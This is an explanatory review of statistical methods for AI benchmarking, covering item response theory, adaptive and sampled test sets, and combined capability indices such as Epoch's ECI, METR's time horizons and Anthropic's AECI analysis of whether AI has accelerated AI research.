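In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) let the items vary between AI models by using an adaptive method, which picks the item with the most information at the current ability estimate at each step. They fitted a separate 2PL to each of six benchmarks, using the results of 102 AI models. Each 2PL had a single ability because versions with several abilities had done worse. The final score is the ability estimate, θ, whereas other methods report a percentage.

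The experiments tested the method on language models partway through training, using 61 to 94 saved versions from each of six training runs. Adaptive testing suits these models because an early version barely beats guessing, while most items may be easy for a late one, so no small fixed set of items works for both.

To measure validity, Hofmann and colleagues checked how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank by accuracy on another benchmark of the same skill. To measure variance, they added up the sizes of all the rises and falls in the training curve and divided the total by the net change from start to finish. A curve that only rises gets a value of about 1.

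With 100 items per benchmark, the average error in rank was 8.7 places for Fluid Benchmarking and 9.8 for tinyBenchmarks, and the variance measure was 6.1 for Fluid Benchmarking and 30.5 for tinyBenchmarks. A comparison with metabench, an earlier IRT method that uses a fixed set of items, helps to separate the effect of the ability scale from that of adaptive selection. At 143 items per benchmark, Fluid Benchmarking and metabench were almost equal on validity, with rank errors of 8.6 and 8.7 places, but Fluid Benchmarking varied far less, at 5.5 against 17.9. This agrees with the researchers' own analysis, in which the ability scale improves validity and adaptive selection reduces variance. Similarly, in Benton's exams, adapting the items to each student added little to the prediction of outside results.

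Fluid Benchmarking estimates a model's ability, θ, and these results do not show that it can also predict a full-benchmark score. The score is the share of the benchmark's items that are marked correct, including any with a wrong answer key. A faulty item with low discrimination may hardly move θ, but it counts as much as any other item in the score. A developer who wants to know whether training is still helping can use θ directly. Someone comparing a new model with published percentages has to convert θ into a score by averaging the curves of all the items, so errors in those curves matter again.

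### When the new model is stronger

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* provides the strongest evidence against predicting scores from a few items. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with more than 80 models per benchmark and, in the main experiments, at most 50 items per new model. They first chose the calibration models at random, so the new models resembled them. Then they calibrated on the weaker half of the models and predicted the scores of the top 30%.

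For similar models, a simple method did better than almost all the others. It tests a model on 50 random items and predicts the full score from the answers using ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the weights small. On average, its error was 37% lower than that from simply averaging a random sample, compared with 25% lower for p-IRT and 30% lower for gp-IRT. Careful item selection therefore matters less than the tinyBenchmarks results suggest, at least with so few items. With 200 items, p-IRT had the lowest error of all 11 methods.

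The table gives average errors in percentage points. Zhang and colleagues adapted AIPW, the method in the last row, from other areas of statistics.

| Method | Similar models, 50 items | Similar models, 200 items | Stronger models, 50 items | Stronger models, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, plain average | 4.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random items, regression | 2.9 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
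| p-IRT | 3.5 | 1.3 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| gp-IRT | 3.3 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

When the new models were stronger than the calibration models, no earlier method consistently beat the plain average. The regression failed badly, probably because it was fitted only to weaker models and so predicted scores like theirs. The IRT methods did much better. A strong model can receive a higher θ than any calibration model, and the item curves extend to that level. But these methods were still less accurate than the plain average, and the gap grew with the number of items. The error of gp-IRT was on average 5% larger than that of the plain average with 50 items, and 17% larger with 200. Extra items reduce the noise in a random sample, but they do not remove the bias of an IRT model that fits the new respondents poorly.

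This seems to conflict with tinyBenchmarks' good results on recent models. The likely explanation is that newer models are not always stronger, since many leaderboard entries are modified copies of a few base models. Zhang and colleagues found that for nearly every method except the plain average, errors grew as a new model's pattern of right and wrong answers became less like those of the calibration models.

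Their split is harsher than everyday practice in that it leaves out the models between the weaker half and the top 30%, whereas a real developer could recalibrate with last month's models. But these methods do worst when a new model is better than all earlier ones, which is when developers and buyers most want an accurate score.

### A correction for random samples

AIPW stands for augmented inverse propensity weighting. It starts with the plain average of a random sample and corrects for the sample being unusually easy or hard. For each new model, it fits a regression that predicts success on an item from the calibration models' results on that item. If the model runs n of N items, the estimate is

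sample score + ((N − n) / N) × (average prediction on the other items − average prediction on the sample)

Suppose again that a model runs 100 of 1,000 items and gets 70% right. If the regression predicts 68% on those 100 items and 66% on the other 900, the sample was slightly easier than the rest, and the estimate is 70 + 0.9 × (66 − 68) = 68.2%. If the regression's predictions are all 10 points too low, the error cancels in the subtraction. This is why AIPW can estimate a stronger model's score accurately when ordinary regression cannot.

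For stronger models, AIPW was more accurate than the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but it reduced error by only 13% with 50 items and 2% with 200. When the new model is very different from the calibration models, the regression predicts little, and AIPW is only about as accurate as a random sample.

Zhang and colleagues also state that a random sample of twice the size outperforms every method, even for similar models. Their averages support this for stronger models, where AIPW with 50 items has an error of 4.0 points, compared with 3.1 for a random sample of 100. But their averages don't support it for similar models, where regression on 50 items has an error of 2.9 points, compared with 3.3 for 100 random items. The choice between one of these methods and a larger random sample therefore depends on whether the calibration models resemble the new one.

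### Replies and new methods in 2026

In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) repeated the test of stronger models on seven benchmarks, using 30 calibration models and a tenth of the items. For similar models, gp-IRT had an average error of 1.9 points, compared with 2.8 for a random sample. Their own method, which picks informative items that don't duplicate one another and includes pairs of answers in the regression, had the lowest error, at 1.5 points.

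When they calibrated on the weaker half and tested on the top 30%, their own method's error rose to 10.5 points. gp-IRT's error rose to 3.7 points, compared with 3.1 for the random sample and 2.9 for AIPW, a difference within the margin of uncertainty. When they calibrated on the bottom 70%, which leaves no gap below the test models, gp-IRT's error was still 3.4 points, compared with 3.1 for the random sample.

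Bowyer and colleagues also held out entire families of models, such as all those from Google. gp-IRT still beat the random sample, with an error of 2.1 points compared with 2.7. The method therefore has less trouble with models from an unfamiliar developer than with models whose ability falls outside the range of earlier ones. They recommend it for tasks such as tracking a training run, where earlier models cover the scores that the new one is likely to reach.

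Another response is to keep the plain average and choose a better random sample. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, point out that AI models tend to fail the same items. An unlucky sample is therefore too easy or too hard for all of them, and testing more models on it does not help. Their BestRand method draws a random pool four times as large as the final test and runs five "probe" models on it. It then draws 128 random subsets of the pool and keeps the one on which the probes' scores are closest to their scores on the whole pool.

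Ling and colleagues tested BestRand on 70 text, image and agent benchmarks. When they built the short tests with weak models and used them on strong ones, BestRand's average error was 1.7 points, compared with 2.0 for an ordinary random sample and 2.5 for tinyBenchmarks. The methods ranked in the same order on new model families and on newer models. However, in the main experiments each method had only five models to learn from, which is far too few to calibrate an IRT model. Running five probes on a pool four times the size of the short test also requires 20 times as many answers as testing one new model, so BestRand saves work only if the short test will be used on many models or the probes' answers already exist.

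Choosing items by IRT information does not reliably solve the problem. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) compared two such methods, one of which accounts for uncertainty in the item parameters. Neither reliably beat random selection, at any subset size, at recovering the model ranking that the full set of items gives. The data covered only 12 models, so poor calibration may again be the cause.

IRT also discards everything about a response except whether it was right. Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, turn the text of each response into a list of numbers and predict a model's score from the scores of models that respond in similar ways. On a suite of 16 tasks, their method had an average error of 7.0 points using one item per task. Using eight items, the error was 8.1 points for the plain average and 13.9 for IRT. On 18 tasks from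 HELM, the plain average of eight items was more accurate than their method, but a combination that included both was the most accurate.

*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that IRT methods often predicted a model's results on tasks it had not attempted much better than several strong baselines did. Its rule for choosing items also considers the price of each one, since one long task can cost as much as many short questions. This reduced the amount of text that models had to process by about a factor of ten, without making the ability estimates much less accurate.

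Zeng and Papailiopoulos predict whole-benchmark scores without using any individual items. They collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, hid some of the scores, and found that they could predict these best using two underlying factors. Because they fit the factors on the log-odds scale, their method closely resembles a 2PL with two abilities. They tested it on 27 newly released models, using only data from before each release plus five of the new model's own scores. The median error on the other scores was 4.8 points, about the same as the error from running 50 random items from each benchmark when the model's accuracy is 50%. That is accurate enough to help a developer decide which benchmarks are worth running, but not to rank models with similar scores.

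## Long-run capability trends from combined benchmarks

A single benchmark can track progress for only a few years, because early models nearly all fail it and later ones nearly all pass. In scores collected by the research institute Epoch AI, Llama 2-7B got 17% on GSM8K in 2023 and the first GPT-4 got 92%, which left later models little room to improve. GPT-4 got only 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, but GPT-5 got 87% in 2025. GPT-5 got 25% on FrontierMath, which is harder still.

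An analyst can compare Llama 2-7B with GPT-5 even if they never took the same test, as long as other models took more than one of these tests. Suppose an old model gets 50% on an easy benchmark, a new model gets 73% on a hard one, and a third model gets 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. If both benchmarks have a discrimination of 1, the third model's log-odds are about 2 on the easy benchmark and −1 on the hard one, so the hard benchmark is 3 units harder. The old model's ability equals the easy benchmark's difficulty, and the new model's ability is 1 unit above the hard benchmark's difficulty. The new model is therefore 4 units ahead of the old one.

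### Fitting one scale to many benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied this idea to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, so about four fifths of the possible combinations of model and benchmark were missing. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, which link the tests too weakly. Their formula is

score = σ(α(C − D))

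where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). This is the 2PL, with C for the model's capability and D for the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, α, reflects how much the tasks within a benchmark vary in difficulty. If they range from very easy to very hard, scores climb slowly as models improve, and α is low.

A program finds the values that bring predicted scores closest to the actual ones, with a small penalty for extreme values. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale's zero and unit by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

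Ordinary IRT uses the answer to each question. Answers to individual questions are often unavailable, so this method uses one average score per model and benchmark instead. As a result, MMLU, with its thousands of questions, counts for no more than a test with a few dozen. Splitting MMLU into two halves and entering both would double its weight without adding any information, but it would not change a fit to individual answers.

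### Growth and the break in 2024

Ho and colleagues measured progress using only models that set a new high when they came out. From 2023 onwards, this frontier rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5 (2.09) and GPT-5 (2.65). Including the sparse data from before 2023 lowers the estimate to 0.42 units a year.

They then looked for acceleration by fitting two straight lines, along with the date at which the slope changes. The best fit put the change in April 2024, with growth of 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after. The ratio of 1.95 was just below their threshold of 2.

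Ho and colleagues tested this detector on simulated data. When they doubled the pace of progress under moderate noise, the detector usually flagged the change within two or three months. But when they simulated steady progress, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% in some conditions. Even if the detector never missed a real acceleration, an alarm at that average false-alarm rate would multiply the odds of one by only 1 / 0.38, or about 2.6. Ho and colleagues recommend using the detector to flag possible accelerations and then checking them against other evidence.

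Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides better evidence for the 2024 break. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and checked how well each predicted later data. It used four measures of capability, including a 2PL fitted to answers to individual mathematics problems. On three of the four, a single straight line did worse than curves that allow for acceleration. The best fit was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

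The fourth measure used WeirdML, in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, although Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models. The other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming. Computers can check answers in these fields, which lets laboratories train models on them directly, so the speed-up may be smaller on tasks that are harder to check.

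### What a point on Epoch's index means

Epoch AI keeps these estimates up to date as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), rescaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Judging by the two models' scores in the original paper, one unit on the paper's scale equals about 24 ECI points, so 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year.

In September 2026, an Epoch data insight estimated that the ECI frontier had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, up from 169 for GPT-6 Astra. On November 17, Epoch reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 is 24 points above GPT-5, which came out 15 months earlier, compared with the gap of about 18 points expected at 14 points a year.

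Because the zero is arbitrary, a model with an ECI of 174 is not 16% more capable than one with 150. The formula can convert an ECI into an expected score on a particular benchmark, which is easier to interpret. The same gain in ECI can raise benchmark scores by very different amounts. On OTIS Mock AIME, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 7% with an ECI of 130, Claude Opus 4 got 60% with an ECI of 140, and GPT-5 got 87% with an ECI of 150. All three would score near the maximum on GSM8K.

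Epoch calls the scale linear and says that a rise from 100 to 110 should, in theory, be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This equality comes from the choice of formula, and the data can't confirm it. Replace C with u = exp(C) and D with v = exp(D), and the formula becomes

score = u^α / (u^α + v^α)

which predicts exactly the same scores. But steady growth of 0.55 units a year in C is now growth of 73% a year in u, so the same record can be described as linear or exponential progress.

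Ho and colleagues also tried a formula in which scores rise in a straight line from 0% to 100%. It fitted about as well as the logistic curve, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.868 compared with 0.864. But the choice of formula changes how much extra capability a given gain in score implies. On the logistic curve, going from 90% to 99% on a benchmark takes as much extra capability as going from 50% to 92%, whereas on the straight line it takes less than a quarter as much.

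Estimated capability gains between models do not always match people's impressions. Many people found the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 less impressive than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but Ho and colleagues estimate that it was larger, at about 1 unit compared with 0.6. They suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change less noticeable, and that the estimate for GPT-3 may be unreliable.

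Epoch replies that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI, and that a change in slope still indicates faster or slower progress. The claim about slope holds for a sharp break, because any smooth rescaling multiplies the slopes just before and just after the break by the same factor, leaving their ratio unchanged. But a rescaling can create or remove a gradual bend, so the claim is wrong in that case.

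### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses a scale with a natural unit. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fitted this curve to each model's successes and failures:

P = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a task takes people, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. If h is one hour, β is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the model has an 88% chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 12% chance of completing a four-hour one.

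This closely resembles IRT, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. The main difference is that human working time fixes the difficulty in advance, so the pool of AI models can't distort it. This avoids Hernández-Orallo's objection that IRT measures AI systems only against one another. But METR has to pay people to attempt the tasks, and a task that takes people a long time is not always hard for an AI model.

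Ho and colleagues checked their capability estimates, C, against METR's time horizons. They fitted a straight line from C to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models with METR results, then tested it on the rest. R² was 0.85, compared with 0.75 for GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon.

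The agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because newer models are better at almost everything, so even measures of quite different skills would rise together. The two measures also overlap in subject, since the 38 benchmarks include software tests such as SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. Laboratories train heavily on programming, which can raise both measures without an equal gain in other skills. A stricter test would compare models released at about the same time, so that the general upward trend could not produce the agreement.

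### Specialised models and the choice of benchmarks

The ECI gives each model one number, although the multidimensional fits to individual answers show that AI abilities do not all improve together. Ho and colleagues saw signs of this in their prediction errors. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, a test of identifying where photographs were taken. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

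Greg Burnham of Epoch analysed essentially the same data in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) and found that two components explained most of the variation in scores. One closely matched general capability. The other, "Claudiness", combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models.

Epoch accepts that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. It now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160. The general score is still a good summary in most cases. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula's predictions had an average R² of 0.81.

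Since models have different strengths, the mix of benchmarks affects the trend. Ho and colleagues re-estimated growth 100 times, randomly dropping some benchmarks each time, and 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, so no small group of benchmarks produces the trend. But this test can't reveal a bias that runs through the whole collection, which Ho and colleagues say probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. METR (2026) similarly limited its finding on Claude Mythos 5.2, calling the model a substantial step above its predecessor "on verifiable tasks".

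Developers may also tune their models to well-known benchmarks. To test for this, Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks for which a major laboratory had published results with benchmarks for which none had. Models looked 0.12 units more capable on the first group, equivalent to two or three months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. Publishing a result is only a rough sign of tuning, so this test could miss a real effect. Epoch reduces the related problem of selective reporting by running some benchmarks itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards.

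The estimates are least certain at the frontier, where low scores can't determine both a benchmark's difficulty and its slope. If the best models score 2% on a new benchmark, its difficulty could be 3.9 units above their ability with a slope of 1, or 1.9 units above with a slope of 2. Ho and colleagues think that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. The estimates change as stronger models arrive, and Epoch warns that a model's ECI can shift even when its own results have not.

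Benchmarks that are too easy cause the opposite problem. They can't put an upper limit on a model's abilities, just as a perfect exam score can't put one on a student's. METR (2026) ran into this even when it tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks.

### Anthropic's search for acceleration

Anthropic uses the same method to look for signs that AI assistance has at least doubled the pace of progress in AI research. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, introduced Anthropic's own version of the index, the AECI. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

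Anthropic split the capability trend for its own frontier models at one of the three models before Mythos Preview and divided the later slope by the earlier one. The card gives a ratio of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which model marks the split. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the card, lists the slopes.

| Split at | AECI points a year before | AECI points a year after | Ratio |
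|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The highest ratio depends on a single step, from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score very uncertain. Anthropic said its greatest uncertainty was the choice of benchmarks, because another reasonable selection could make the model look stronger or weaker.

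Some readers considered what would happen if the fastest pace continued. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes a scenario in which the time horizon doubles every month, assuming Mythos Preview was not an outlier. Later models fit the two lower ratios better. In November 2026, METR estimated that AECI progress had accelerated 1.9-fold since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The new trend was about 29 points a year.

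The result still depends on how the analyst draws the trend lines. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a thread on the discussion forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with different sets of models. The data also fitted a one-off jump with the first Mythos model, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before.

A steeper slope does not reveal its cause. Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled its pace of progress in the period before Mythos Preview:

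- The staff involved said that people had made the main advances without significant help from AI.
- The slope reflects the work that went into building Mythos Preview, so it can't show how much Mythos Preview itself speeds up later research.
- Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but research also needs computing power, and Anthropic calculated that overall progress would be less than twice as fast.
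- Several early reports of major contributions by the model turned out to be smaller, or different in kind, when Anthropic followed them up.

The first reason is the most direct and the hardest to check, because Anthropic kept the details of the advances secret. The second is sound, but it means the AECI can show an acceleration only after it has begun.

Anthropic later concluded that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration" either. It reached the same decision on Mythos 5.2, and Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He cited METR's report, which he read as estimating that AI research at Anthropic was going about 1.9 times as fast, and potentially up to 3 times. EconoTimes reported that METR thought AI had probably driven much of the gain in AECI progress, though METR had no decisive evidence.

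The blogger nostalgebraist proposed another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024. On the public ECI, the 2024 break came from OpenAI's models, while Anthropic's models sped up only in late 2025. Each company's rate of improvement roughly doubled once. Anthropic's acceleration could therefore reflect the same gain from training reasoning models, a year later. Few people credited AI assistance for OpenAI's break, because AI agents were much weaker in 2024.

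The public scores fit this account, but they also fit one in which coding agents sped up Anthropic's research. Choosing between the two requires evidence from inside the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used such evidence, but much of it had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.
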